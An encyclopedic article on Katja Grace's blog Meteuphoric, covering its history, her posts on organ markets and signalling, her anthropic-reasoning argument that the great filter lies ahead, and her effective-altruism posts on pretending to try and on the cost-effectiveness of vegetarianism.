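# Meteuphoric: Katja Grace's blog on anthropic reasoning, signalling, ethics and AI

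## The blog, its author and the ideas it assumes

Meteuphoric is a blog by Katja Grace, who later became lead researcher of AI Impacts, a project that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop. Its posts are mostly short and cover ethics, economics, the motives behind ordinary social behaviour, and anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that you exist and from where you find yourself in it. Grace's *SIA doomsday*, posted on 23 March 2010, uses anthropic reasoning to argue that the main obstacle between dead matter and a spacefaring civilisation probably lies in humanity's future.

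The blog is at least sixteen months older than that argument. Meteuphoric's *Dying for a donation*, a defence of markets in human organs, is dated 6 November 2008 and has a Blogspot address. The piece had already run in Woroni, the Australian National University's student newspaper, and in the comments Grace apologises for a slow reply because of exams. The blog later moved to WordPress and then to a .com domain. A February 2015 notice, Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric*, still links to the WordPress address, so the second move may have come after that, but this is weak evidence because old links often stay in use.

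It is harder to say when the blog ended. The closest thing to an end came in October 2020, when Grace announced a new blog, world spirit sock puppet, in *Yet another world spirit sock puppet* (2020). But the name stayed in use. LessWrong, a discussion forum that carries copies of many of the posts, files the 2020 announcement under "Meteuphoric". Grace's Substack newsletter, *world spirit sock stack*, has a Meteuphoric section, which includes a post from April 2026, *AI* (2026). The newsletter also has a section for Worldly Positions, a Tumblr blog whose archive she brought over, as she recounts in *Worldly Positions archive briefly with private drafts*. No explanation by Grace of the name Meteuphoric has been found.

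### The setting and the subjects

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile, *Katja Grace*, Grace was a student at the Australian National University's Fenner School of Environment and Society and had been a visiting fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the first, which was based at Oxford. The second, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, combined two subjects that people around both institutes often argued about.

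The other important neighbour was Robin Hanson, an economist whose blog Overcoming Bias took up several of Meteuphoric's arguments. Hanson had invented the idea of the great filter, and *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, a later forum post, reports that Hanson, Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman discussed Grace's use of it. So a student's blog had a small but unusually well-qualified readership. It helps to know this when reading the posts, because Grace tends to assume that the reader already knows the jargon and has heard the obvious replies.

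Grace wrote Meteuphoric's organ-market post for a student newspaper, but it gives a fair idea of her method. She starts from the fact that most people hate the idea of organ markets while patients die on waiting lists, and she treats that hatred as what needs explaining. Then she answers the objections one at a time. She argues that if selling a kidney is wrong because it turns a person into a commodity, then so is renting out one's time to an employer, and a job can use up more of a limited lifespan than losing a kidney would. If poverty makes the seller's choice unfree, a ban removes the better of two options and leaves the seller just as poor. She also thinks unpaid donation puts more pressure on people than a market would, because a man whose brother needs a kidney can hardly refuse.

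That last point is in tension with the one before it. Grace grants that the brother was better off before anyone could ask him, which implies that a new option can hurt the person who gets it. She anticipates this objection by saying that the poor seller, unlike the brother, is "disconnected" from the patient. That is true, but a poor seller could still be pressured by a creditor, or by a family that now knows how much a kidney sells for.

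Other posts set out a puzzle and leave it open. In *Why do ‘respectable’ women want dead husbands?*, Grace asks why some wives fight their husbands' plans to sign up for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. She lists nine proposed explanations, some of them Hanson's, with an objection in brackets after each. She says none is satisfying and asks for more.

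One of the nine explanations is that wives object more often merely because most of the people who sign up are heterosexual men. Against this, she found that the interfering partner was a man in only four of around ninety cases recorded between 1978 and 1986, while roughly a quarter of the members of Alcor, a cryonics organisation, were women. That membership figure would suggest a little over twenty men. But a commenter pointed out that many of the women who join are the wives of men who joined first, and these husbands were never going to object. The expected share of men is therefore lower than a quarter, though nobody in the thread worked out how much lower.

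*Be your conformist approval seeking self* is about the common advice to be yourself. Nobody recommends trying harder to follow the crowd. Yet people don't praise the way someone behaves when no one is watching, such as leaving dirty cups around, and the individuality they do admire seems meant for an audience. Posts like this one are about signalling, which means acting to show others a quality one has or wants them to think one has. Signalling was also a favourite theme of Hanson's.

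The Lifeboat profile also highlights "Ignorance of non-existent preferences", "Externalizing between conformers", "When is investment procrastination?" and "Free will isn't a concept (unless you mean determinism)". These titles are a reasonable sample of the blog's mix of subjects. The anthropic posts are the most technical, and they depend on four ideas that Grace mostly took from other people.

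### The great filter

We see no sign of other civilisations. Our galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, many of them older than the Sun, and a civilisation that spread from star to star should by now be visible from here or have arrived. In the 1990s Hanson inferred that there must be at least one step between lifeless matter and expansion through space that almost nothing gets past. The great filter is whatever makes the whole process so improbable.

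*The Great Filter*, an academic paper on the idea, describes a path from a habitable but lifeless planet, through successive stages of life, to a "colonization explosion". An early filter blocks this path before the stage humanity has reached, while a late filter blocks it between that stage and expansion into space.

The distinction matters because the less likely planets were to get as far as humanity has, the more likely they could be to complete the rest of the road. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion planets could have started on this road and that none has produced a visible civilisation. Then the chance of going all the way is probably not much more than one in a billion. That chance is the chance of getting as far as humanity has, multiplied by the chance of getting from here to the stars. If the first is one in a billion, the past accounts for the whole filter and the second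 can be close to one. If the first is as high as one in a thousand, the second has to be about one in a million. So evidence that life starts easily, or that intelligence evolves easily, should lower our estimate of humanity's chance of reaching the stars.

A late filter need not mean extinction, since a civilisation that survives for a very long time but never leaves home also fails to pass it. The reasoning also assumes that expanding civilisations would be noticeable, which some people dispute. To work out where the filter lies, and not just how large it is, Grace needed a rule for what our existence at this stage of development is evidence for.

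### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

The two main candidates start the same way. You list the worlds you might be living in and give each a prior probability, meaning the probability you would assign before taking your own existence into account. You then count the people in each world who could be you, given everything you know about yourself.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) weights each possible world by the *fraction* of its reference class who could be you. The reference class is the set of observers among whom you count yourself, such as all humans or all conscious beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each world by the *number* of people in it who could be you. If *n* people in a world could be you and the reference class there has *r* members, SSA multiplies the world's prior by *n*/*r* and SIA multiplies it by *n*.

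SSA and SIA often agree. In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, a post that expands a page of her thesis, Grace illustrates SSA with people in silly hats. To add numbers to her example, suppose there are two equally likely worlds of ten people each, with one hat in the first and nine in the second. You are wearing a hat and have not looked at the others. Under SSA you compare 1/10 with 9/10, and under SIA you compare 1 with 9. Either way, the second world is nine times as likely, as common sense would suggest.

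They give different answers when the worlds differ in total population. For example, two worlds with equal priors might each contain exactly one person in your position, but the first has 10 people in all and the second has 1,000. SSA gives them weights of 1/10 and 1/1,000, which favours the small world by 100 to 1 and raises your confidence that you live in it from 50 per cent to about 99.

This is a small version of the doomsday argument. The people in each world stand for all the humans who will ever live, in order of birth, and your position is your place in that order, say seventh. Both worlds have a seventh human, but humanity ends after three more births in the first and after another 993 in the second. Being seventh is much more likely in the first world, so under SSA you should give much more weight to the short future. The general conclusion is that humanity will probably end sooner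 than other evidence suggests, because a long future would make our early place in history unlikely.

The argument shifts the odds, but the result also depends on where they started. Someone who began 99 per cent sure of the larger world would end up just under 50 per cent sure, which is still a very large change to make from knowing one's place in a queue.

SSA's results also depend heavily on the reference class, and SSA doesn't specify how to choose it. Suppose the extra 990 people in the larger world are descendants so altered by technology that you don't count them as the kind of observer you might have been. Both reference classes now have ten members, so the weights are equal and the shift disappears, even though the worlds themselves haven't changed. Grace sets the matter aside in a footnote, remarking that the reference class may be anything, which is fair for her purposes there.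 But this dependence is uncomfortable in a rule we are supposed to use to predict how long humanity will last.

SIA removes both problems. Grace writes in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* that applying SIA is equivalent to applying SSA and then multiplying by the total population. In the example, that gives 1/10 × 10 for the small world and 1/1,000 × 1,000 for the large one. Both equal 1, so the odds are even again. The choice of reference class no longer matters either, because you multiply by the same total you divided by. SIA's supporters therefore thought they had disposed of the doomsday argument.

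The drawback of this cancellation is that SIA requires you to strongly favour the larger world before you know which person you are. Suppose you know only that you are one of the people in one of these worlds. Under SIA you should already favour the larger world by 100 to 1, since it has a hundred times as many people you might be. Learning that you are seventh still causes the doomsday shift towards the smaller world, but this only brings the odds back to even.

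Bostrom used a story about a presumptuous philosopher to make SIA look absurd. Physicists are about to test two theories of the universe, one of which implies vastly more observers than the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. People who accept SIA have to accept something like this conclusion, and many do, because they think SSA's results are at least as strange.

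SIA does not always cancel the shift that SSA produces, which is the point of the two dimensions in Grace's title. In the doomsday argument, each world has one person in your position, and the worlds differ only in how many people are *unlike* you. If instead each world has exactly one person you know you are not, then 9 people might be you in the world of 10, and 999 in the world of 1,000. Under SSA the weights are 9/10 and 999/1,000, which slightly favours the larger world. SIA multiplies these weights by total population to give 9 and 999, so it strengthens SSA's shift and favours the larger world by 111 to 1.

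If the people like you are those alive now and the others come later, the favoured world is one whose population is about to collapse. Grace calls this a sort of doomsday argument in its own right. This case seldom comes up on Earth, because we know roughly how many people are alive today and are mostly ignorant about the future. But nobody knows how many creatures on other planets have reached about our level of technology or how many have gone beyond it, and Grace built the argument of March 2010 on our ignorance of both numbers.

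## The argument that the great filter lies ahead

Grace's March 2010 argument can be shown in a diagram of three equally likely worlds, each with three planets. The worlds differ only in whether the filter comes before life, before intelligence, or before space colonisation. In each of the first two worlds, one planet gets as far as humanity has. In the third, all three do. Under SIA, you count the planets that get this far, because any of them could be yours. Three of the five are in the late-filter world, so its probability rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

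The argument relies only on SIA and the observation that we see no alien civilizations, and uses no information about nuclear weapons, pandemics or anything else that might stop us. Grace warned that the diagram is simplified, since a real filter could consist of several unlikely steps and there are many more planets than it shows.

More planets make the shift much bigger. In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), her honours thesis, Grace imagines someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter is ahead of us, and otherwise expects at least about one in ten civilisations at our stage to expand through space. After applying SIA, this person should be fairly confident that half the filter is ahead. Suppose that one star in 10²² produces a civilisation that expands through space. If half the filter is ahead (counting in powers of ten), one star in 10¹¹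 produces a civilisation at our stage. If nearly all of it is behind us, at most one in 10²¹ does. Having half the filter ahead therefore means at least ten billion times as many civilisations like ours, which turns odds of a billion to one against into ten to one in favour. The presumptuous philosopher reasons in the same way about physics.

Hanson could not easily reject the argument. He had proposed the great filter himself, and he had rejected the ordinary doomsday argument because he preferred SIA. In *Very Bad News*, he goes through Grace's diagram and says he will "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. He adds that he is now far more eager to improve refuges, and that Grace deserves gratitude for the warning. Refuges may not be the right response, because if the argument is correct, nearly every civilisation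 at our stage has failed to expand, and presumably some of them built refuges too.

### Why SIA makes this doomsday argument stronger

In the ordinary doomsday argument, SIA cancels SSA's shift, but in Grace's three worlds it adds to the shift, because the number of people in your position varies too. Her two-dimensional account predicts this. For example, suppose that one planet in each of the three worlds eventually colonises space, and that its colonists outnumber the people on a planet like ours by nine to one. If your reference class includes the colonists, SSA gives each early-filter world a weight of 1/10 and the late-filter world 3/12. These weights favour the late filter over either alternative by 2.5 to 1, and SIA raises the ratio to 3 to 1.

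Other reference classes give different answers under SSA. If you count only people at our stage, everyone in the class could be you, so the probabilities don't change. If you add the animals that came before intelligence, a filter between animals and people becomes less likely, because it would leave many animals for every person. A filter before life doesn't become less likely in this way, because it reduces animals and people alike. The table gives the resulting probabilities, assuming that each planet with life has had as many animals as a planet like ours has people.

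| Where the filter is | SIA | SSA, our stage only | SSA, our stage and colonists | SSA, our stage and animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1/5 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/5 |
| Before intelligence | 1/5 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/5 |
| Before space colonisation | 3/5 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 2/5 |

Grace makes a wider claim in her thesis than in the blog post. She argues that we should think human extinction more likely than we did if we are confident that one of three rules is correct, even without knowing which. Two of the rules are SIA and SSA, though she notes that SSA gives different results with some parameters. The third is full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which the statistician Radford Neal had proposed as a replacement for both.

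Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (FNC), recommends taking account of everything you remember, even the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only as evidence that *someone* in the universe has those memories, ignoring the fact that it is you. Any one person has a minute chance of having exactly your memories, so doubling the number of people like you roughly doubles the chance that somebody does. FNC therefore usually gives the same answer as SIA, without requiring a choice of reference class. Neal also thinks the absence of aliens gives some grounds for pessimism about our future, though he considers this pessimism milder than the doomsday argument's and attributes it to empirical evidence, not anthropic reasoning.

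The agreement among SIA, SSA and FNC is weaker support than it seems, because SIA and FNC involve nearly the same calculation and SSA agrees with them only for some reference classes. Someone who accepts SSA and includes only people at humanity's stage in the reference class has no reason to change their mind about where the filter lies.

FNC makes it easier to see what went wrong with one objection to Grace. In *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, a writer whom the commenters call Brian pointed out that your experiences include many details about Earth, such as its mass, its soil and the history of its species. No alien within any reasonable distance could share those experiences. So there is exactly one place where you could be, whether the filter is early or late, and the number of other civilisations shouldn't matter.

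Brian later withdrew this. He had compared "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth", but both assume that you exist on Earth, which is what needs explaining. Suppose there are four planets, and that you will exist if there is life on Earth. With an early filter, only one of the four has life, so your chance of existing is 1/4. With a late filter, all four have life, so you are certain to exist. Your existence therefore favours the late filter by four to one, even though there is at most one of you in either case.

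### Priors and timing

One early supporter of the argument soon turned against it on LessWrong, complaining that it depends on the choice of priors and ignores time.

The complaint about priors used four possible worlds, two with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, the large world has twice as many civilisations at our level as the small one. If each world has a prior of 1/4, SIA raises the two large worlds to 1/3 and lowers the two small ones to 1/6, so the chance of a late filter stays at 1/2. With some other priors, SIA even makes an early filter more likely. If the small early-filter world has a prior of 1/30, the large one 2/30, the small late-filter world 18/30 and the large one 9/30, SIA raises the probability of an early filter from 1/10 to 5/41, or about 12 per cent.

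Grace replied that, for any given size of world, SIA still makes a late filter more likely. An early-filter world needs more planets to produce the same number of civilisations, so the example depends on the assumption that early-filter worlds are bigger. She compared this to drawing numbered balls from one of two urns, one with only odd numbers and the other with both odd and even. Drawing number 17 is evidence for the odd urn. The evidence disappears if you suppose that someone would have drawn twice as many balls from the mixed urn, but you would need a reason to suppose that.

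Grace seems to be right about this. If the size of a world has no connection with where its filter is, the sizes average out, and only the share of planets that reach our stage matters. The four worlds show that SIA and an empty sky can't establish where the filter is without some assumption about priors, but Grace needs only a mild one.

Timing is a harder problem. A civilisation that arose two thousand years after its galaxy formed, and saw no aliens, would have little reason to suspect a filter, because it might be the first. One that arose after a trillion years and saw none would have overwhelming evidence for a filter. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, so we should apply SIA only to civilisations that reach our level at about the same time as we do. Many such civilisations existing now would be evidence of a late filter only if many earlier ones had time to expand but failed to.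 But perhaps life started slowly everywhere and nothing blocked it, so the galaxy is now full of civilisations that are all about to start expanding. SIA also boosts the probability of this world, which has no filter.

So many civilisations appearing at about the same time would be a remarkable coincidence, though, in a galaxy more than ten billion years old, where even a million years' head start is tiny. The objector also thought such a world very improbable, and still suspected that working through the possibilities would show that SIA slightly raises the chance of doom.

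Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, did some of that work. Their model concerns civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy, and it includes the date. They count only observers at our stage who find themselves in unoccupied space 13.8 billion years after the big bang. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear, *q* the fraction of them that go on to expand, and *v* the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. The number of observers like us is then proportional to

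γ × e^(−γ*q**v*³*s*)

The exponential is the share of space that is still empty, and *s* is a constant that depends on the present date and the history of planet formation. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude of γ as equally likely, which gives a prior proportional to 1/γ. This cancels the γ at the front, and summing over all values of γ leaves 1/(*q**v*³*s*). So applying SIA means dividing your prior for *q* by *q*, and your prior for *v* by *v*³. Someone evenly split between *q* = 1/2 and *q* = 1/10 should then favour 1/10 by five to one. The present date doesn't affect the result, because *s* is the same for every hypothesis.

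This doesn't fully answer the timing objection, because the model assumes that the rate at which civilisations appear follows the rate at which planets formed several billion years earlier. That rules out many civilisations suddenly appearing today. The assumption seems reasonable, and if it is, Grace's conclusion also holds in a model quite different from hers.

Harmless explanations, such as civilisations that survive but prefer to stay at home, can't account for all of the pessimism either. If *q* is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of then choosing to expand, with independent priors for each, the same calculation lowers both, so survival looks less likely too. A thorough survey of the sky that found nobody wouldn't change the estimate of *q*. Only our own successful expansion would restore the original estimate.

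The shift in *v* is so large that Olson and Ord can offer a test. Someone evenly divided between top speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light should become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower one. If very fast probes start to look practical, that would discredit both the prediction about speed and the prediction about human survival. The test is complicated because finding an empty sky weakens the prediction about speed, and Olson and Ord leave open how much of the necessary searching astronomers have already done.

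A civilisation may also fail to expand through no fault of its own. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) begins with the same conflict between the crowded universe that SIA leads us to expect and the silence we observe. It proposes to resolve the conflict with a destructive "infection" that suppresses observers, and takes the conflict as tacit support for that idea. The support is indirect, because any other late filter would resolve the conflict equally well.

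### Simulations and infinite universes

The argument so far assumes that everyone at our stage lives on a planet whose civilisation hasn't yet reached the stars. Xu and Shulman (2021) question this in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. A civilisation that did expand could run computer simulations containing far more people with experiences like ours than all the unsimulated planets combined. SIA favours worlds with many such people, so it favours worlds with these simulations. If a galaxy with an expanding civilisation contained a trillion times as many observers like us as a galaxy full of doomed civilisations, SIA would favour expansion by a trillion to one, other things being equal. We would then probably be living in a simulation run by a civilisation that had passed the filter, and we could learn little from SIA about late filters in the world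 outside.

It is hard to accept Grace's argument and reject this one, because anyone who lets a count of observers overturn a billion-to-one prior has no obvious point at which to stop doing so. Xu and Shulman are pointing out what SIA implies, without endorsing it themselves.

Our prospects are not much better if we are simulated. One reader replied that simulating a civilisation's early history takes far fewer resources than simulating its spread across the galaxies, so most simulated civilisations like ours would presumably end before they reached that stage. If we assume instead that we are not in a simulation, the simulated people drop out of the count and Grace's argument works as before. It may make sense to plan for that case, since our choices probably matter much more if we are not simulated. So the objection changes what SIA implies about the universe more than it changes what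 someone who accepts SIA should do.

Infinite universes cause a different problem. If you give any chance to a universe with infinitely many people like you, SIA makes you certain you live in one. But every such universe has infinitely many planets at our stage, whether there is one around each star or one in every billion galaxies, so counting them no longer favours a weak early filter. Olson and Ord avoid this by counting observers per unit of volume. That is sensible, but it is an addition to SIA that someone could reasonably reject.

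### Whether to accept SIA at all

There is no settled view. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critique of SIA, finds no compelling evidence for it except that it cancels the doomsday argument, and treats the presumptuous philosopher as a serious problem. Grace's result makes that cancellation less attractive, at least to anyone who adopted SIA hoping for a longer future.

Some later work is more favourable to SIA. In *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford thesis that acknowledges Grace as a philosophical interlocutor, Carlsmith (2022) argues that SIA is better than SSA and that we should consider accepting what it implies in the presumptuous philosopher case. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in the philosophy journal Synthese, goes further and argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some stranger conclusions.

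One of the strange things comes from a story of Bostrom's in which Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam would like to avoid hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Without SIA, Adam should think it extremely unlikely that he would be one of the first two people out of billions, so he should confidently expect the deer. Bostrom accepts this because he thinks probabilistic reasoning will always mislead some people in unusual positions. Leaving future people out of the reference class also avoids the conclusion, but the Synthese paper calls this parochial and argues that it ignores evidence. The story is a problem for SSA, though whether it is worse than telling physicists to cancel their experiment is largely a matter of taste.

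Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think the presumptuous conclusions are bad enough to need a new rule. They object that under FNC, someone who knows only that she exists, and who starts with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, should be 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Their alternative, full indexical conditioning, multiplies the chance that someone with her memories exists by the chance of picking her from all observers. If there are *M* observers, and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly her, the product is ε*M* × 1/*M* = ε. The size of the population cancels, so her existence shows only that the universe probably wasn't going to be empty.

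This removes the preference for weak early filters that Grace's argument relies on under SIA. But it also brings back the ordinary doomsday argument, because the new rule still penalises a long human future in proportion to the number of people in it. Brewer and colleagues accept that penalty and describe it as mild. If the reference class includes the colonists from the earlier example, their rule gives the same answer as SSA for Grace's three worlds, and the probability of a late filter still rises from 1/3 to 5/9.

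## Social motives and the cost of doing good: two posts on effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find and do whatever helps others most with the resources they have. In two posts about it, Grace defends two things its members often feel guilty about: doing good partly to impress other people, and eating meat.

### Pretending to really try

Grace wrote "In praise of pretending to really try" in reply to Ben Kuhn, who ran a student effective altruism group at Harvard. In *A critique of effective altruism*, Kuhn (2013) tried to make the strongest case he could against a movement he believed in. He summed up much of the movement as "pretending to actually try".

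Kuhn used himself as an example of plain pretending. For a while he had planned to improve the world by writing software to check mathematical proofs, so that more people could learn higher maths. Programming and higher maths were the two things he was best at. A pretender, in his sense, responds to social pressure by taking the first respectable idea that comes to mind. Someone who is actually trying compares the options and picks the best, even if that means running a student group despite being a comparatively bad leader. Kuhn thought effective altruists had learned to see this difference but went no further. They ruled out the options that looked bad by the movement's standards and chose whatever they liked from the rest.

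Grace defines really trying as putting all your effort into the actions you believe will do most for your goals. Pretending to try means choosing actions to give observers the impression that you are trying. Pretending to really try means doing this for more demanding observers, who ask both whether you are making an effort and whether your choice makes sense as the best one available to you.

These definitions differ slightly from Kuhn's. His pretender is lazy about choosing, while Grace's is trying to impress other people. The two often go together, but a person can choose carefully because a rival will check, and someone who doesn't care about approval can still take the first idea they find.

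Grace advises the movement to pretend more convincingly that it is really trying, rather than strive to really try. A community changes what people do mainly by letting them watch, copy and approve of one another, so most of what people do *because* they belong to one will be pretending. She argues that shaming them out of it won't make them start really trying. She also thinks the call to really try defeats itself, because anyone who acts on Kuhn's criticism is still responding to social pressure, so at best Kuhn gets better pretending. The one exception she can think of is social pressure that somehow makes people stop responding to social pressure.

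The community can raise the standard for looking as if you are trying. People could once meet it by giving some money to charity. Once enough others had pointed out that this often achieves little, they had to do better to convince anyone, including themselves. Critics are therefore useful when they name concrete things that a person who was really trying would do. Grace grants that really trying is better for an individual, since someone who really tries can still copy the pretenders when that is useful. But she doesn't think anyone can make a whole movement really try.

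Part of this is true by definition. If "pretending" covers nearly everything people do under a community's influence, communities produce a lot of it. The claim that pretending to a high standard does almost as much good as the real thing needs defending, and whether it is true depends on how much the audience can see.

### What the audience can't check

In a later interview, *Ben Kuhn on the effective altruist movement*, Kuhn gave a good example of the danger that donors who want to look good will choose projects for their appearance. PlayPumps were merry-go-rounds that pumped water in developing countries. They looked clever and attracted a lot of money and celebrity endorsements, but turned out to be very expensive, inefficient and prone to breaking down.

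Kuhn doubted that effective altruists would ever have endorsed PlayPumps, because they are much better than the general public at telling what works. He thought people still wanted to look good, but now to the movement instead of to outsiders, and that this probably led to much more good per dollar. Grace says something similar. By the time of the interview, Kuhn had come to think that the problem was probably not huge, though he wasn't sure why.

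Even a better audience can't check everything. In *A critique of effective altruism*, Kuhn complains that effective altruists insist on rigour when recommending charities but go by gut feeling when choosing a career or deciding whether to give now or later. You can easily compare a friend's donation with the short list of charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity research organisation, but it is much harder to tell whether she chose the best career she could. Kuhn also thought too many people gave to global health, which GiveWell had picked because it was the only field with enough data, not because it was known to be the best cause. He later admitted that he had been overconfident about where people's donations went. But if his impressions were roughly right, they are what you would expect if people meet a high standard mainly where others can hold them to it.

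Grace accepts that a community will favour visible actions. Her remedy only works if somebody keeps finding flaws in the pretence, and that person needs a motive too, perhaps approval. One commenter told Kuhn, unkindly, that his critique was the sort of heresy that lands you a cushy professorship. If so, finding fault can also impress people, which helps Grace's case. But a community is likely to reward the criticisms it already half agrees with. A reader of Grace's post suggested that one way to really try is to oppose how your community does things while staying in it, but could think of no good way to encourage this in a group that anyone can join.

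Higher standards also make it harder to be honest. Kuhn quotes a friend, John Sturm, who wanted children, suspected that the movement's ethics made this a big mistake, and didn't care. When people asked, he found it easier to say that children would make him happier and more productive, which he didn't believe. A community that expects more will hear more excuses like this, and some people will believe them.

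This was close to Kuhn's main worry, that a movement held together by social pressure gets worse at correcting its beliefs. Grace's post is mostly about how much good people do, and on that question her case is stronger than Kuhn's. A donation to a good charity helps just as much if the donor was showing off. But an argument made to show off may lead people who rely on it to do the wrong thing.

Other writers have defended signalling for different reasons. Amanda Askell, in *Some noise on signaling* (2017), objects to blanket accusations of "virtue signaling" against people who give publicly or become vegan, because blameworthy signalling is hard to tell apart from innocent behaviour. Holly Elmore values costly signals of virtue as one of the few ways to find out whether people follow through on their principles. This matters less to Grace, who thinks a dedicated pretender can be very valuable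 whatever their character. Her plan might even undermine the signals Elmore values, because the better people get at pretending, the less you can learn about them from what they do.

Grace had already written about approval-seeking in *Be your conformist approval seeking self*, and she has kept returning to the subject. She talked about being "groupstruck" in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Dealing with our "groupstruckness" and "boundedness" (with Katja Grace)* (2022). In May 2025 she published "Association taxes are collusion subsidies", about the norm that lets people blame Alice for associating with an objectionable Bob.

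### The price of a chicken dinner

Not eating meat is an unusually visible sacrifice. Grace's "When should an Effective Altruist be vegetarian?" (2014) responds to people who wondered why more effective altruists didn't make it. She says she isn't a vegetarian because she doesn't think it is an effective way to be altruistic. In the terms of her earlier post, she is telling the audience that it has been looking for the wrong thing.

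Grace thinks vegetarians should ask whether they could do more good for the same small sacrifice. She thinks most of them ask instead whether the animal's suffering is worse than their own loss of pleasure, which it usually is. A friend might give substantial sums to whichever charity has a collecting tin in the shop, because otherwise she would spend the money on doughnuts and dresses. Her donations do more good than the doughnuts, but you would still tell her to decide how much to give away and then send it somewhere better. Grace wants people to treat inconvenience the same way. You could eat meat and put up with something more useful instead, such as eating cheaply and donating the savings, or working through a five-minute break.

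To assess the alternatives, she estimates what it would cost to do as much good as replacing one meat meal with a vegetarian one. She uses chicken, which people had told her is particularly bad to eat, and assumes a meal contains 200 calories of it. A whole chicken costs about as much as 800 calories of chicken breast, so she counts the meal as a quarter of a chicken's life. Farmers slaughter meat chickens at 35 to 49 days old, and she rounds up to get 12.5 days of suffering per meal.

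The cheapest way to make up for this is to donate $0.08 to the Humane League, a charity that mostly persuades people to become vegetarian. Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for others, estimated that the Humane League spared 3.4 animals per dollar. Or you could lose $0.50 by buying free-range eggs and reselling them as ordinary ones. A free-range egg cost about four cents more and represented roughly a day of a hen's life, so 12.5 days cost about 50 cents.

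The last comparison is with charities that help people. Here Grace assumes that preventing a day of chicken suffering is worth as much as giving someone a day of good human life. GiveWell's earlier estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation then gives a price of $1.94. The higher figure comes from SCI, a charity that treats people for parasitic worms. The median estimate among GiveWell's staff was that it cost $5,936 to do as much good through SCI as saving a life, which they counted as 37 years of healthy life:

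$5,936 × (12.5 ÷ 365.25) ÷ 37 = $5.49

Using one employee's most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates for deworming would have given $1.40 and $45.98, so even the well-researched part of the calculation is uncertain by a factor of more than thirty.

Anyone repeating the calculation today would need new numbers. The prices are from 2014, except the egg price, which is from 2004, and the recommendations behind them have changed too. GiveWell wasn't recommending the malaria charity when Grace wrote, but put it back on its list later that year, and in 2022 it removed deworming from its top charities. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) quotes a summary of one critic's case, including the point that evaluators have stopped endorsing some charities because their effects are uncertain.

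### Six discounts

Grace then lists six reasons to think avoiding meat does less good than this, and guesses a multiplier for each.

| Reason | Multiplier | Divides the price by |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens have small brains and may matter less | 0.05 | 20 |
| Helping animals does little for the long-term future | 0.1 | 10 |
| The chickens' lives may be worth living | 0.2 | 5 |
| If you buy less meat, others buy more | 0.5 | 2 |
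| Growing vegetables harms animals too | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Estimates get worse when people check them | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Their product is about 0.0004, which lowers the GiveWell price to between $0.0008 and $0.002 a meal. Grace would often pay at least a couple of dollars extra to eat meat, so by her figures abstaining would waste more than 99.9 per cent of the sacrifice.

The first three discounts divide the price by 1,000, and the other three by only about 2.5. The first three also rely most on guesswork, about how much a chicken matters, whether its life is better than nothing, and what will affect the distant future, which Grace calls very debatable. With only the other three discounts, the GiveWell price would be between about $0.79 and $2.22. That is close to what she would pay for the meat, so her conclusion would no longer be obvious.

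She also applies too many discounts to the animal charities. She drops the one about the future, because it affects both sides equally, and gets $0.0003 for the Humane League and $0.002 for the eggs. But a chicken that the Humane League spares has the same small brain as one you eat, and its life is just as likely to have been worth living, so those two discounts should cancel as well. That raises the Humane League price to about three cents. For the eggs, cancelling only the discount for small brains gives about four cents.

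This correction makes the sum less dramatic but hardly affects the argument, because three cents is still much less than two dollars. Even with no discounts, the Humane League estimate would have to be about 25 times too optimistic before someone willing to pay $2 for meat should give it up. You also don't need a view on how much a chicken matters compared with a person, because both sides of the comparison concern chickens. Grace's post would have been stronger if she had put this comparison first and left out the fractions of a cent.

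### The replies

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Grace cross-posted the piece, complained that all six adjustments count against vegetarianism and suggested several in its favour. The commenter argued that the Humane League figure was probably too optimistic, free-range hens still suffer, living on a factory farm may be worse than a painless death, and giving up meat gets easier with practice. They also thought the discount for vegetables probably goes in the wrong direction, since farmed chickens eat crops too. This last point seems right, but changing the 0.9 to 1.1 would raise the price by less than a quarter. The point about the Humane League is more serious. Grace marks vegetarianism down because nobody has checked it as carefully as GiveWell's charities, and the same discount should apply to the Humane League.

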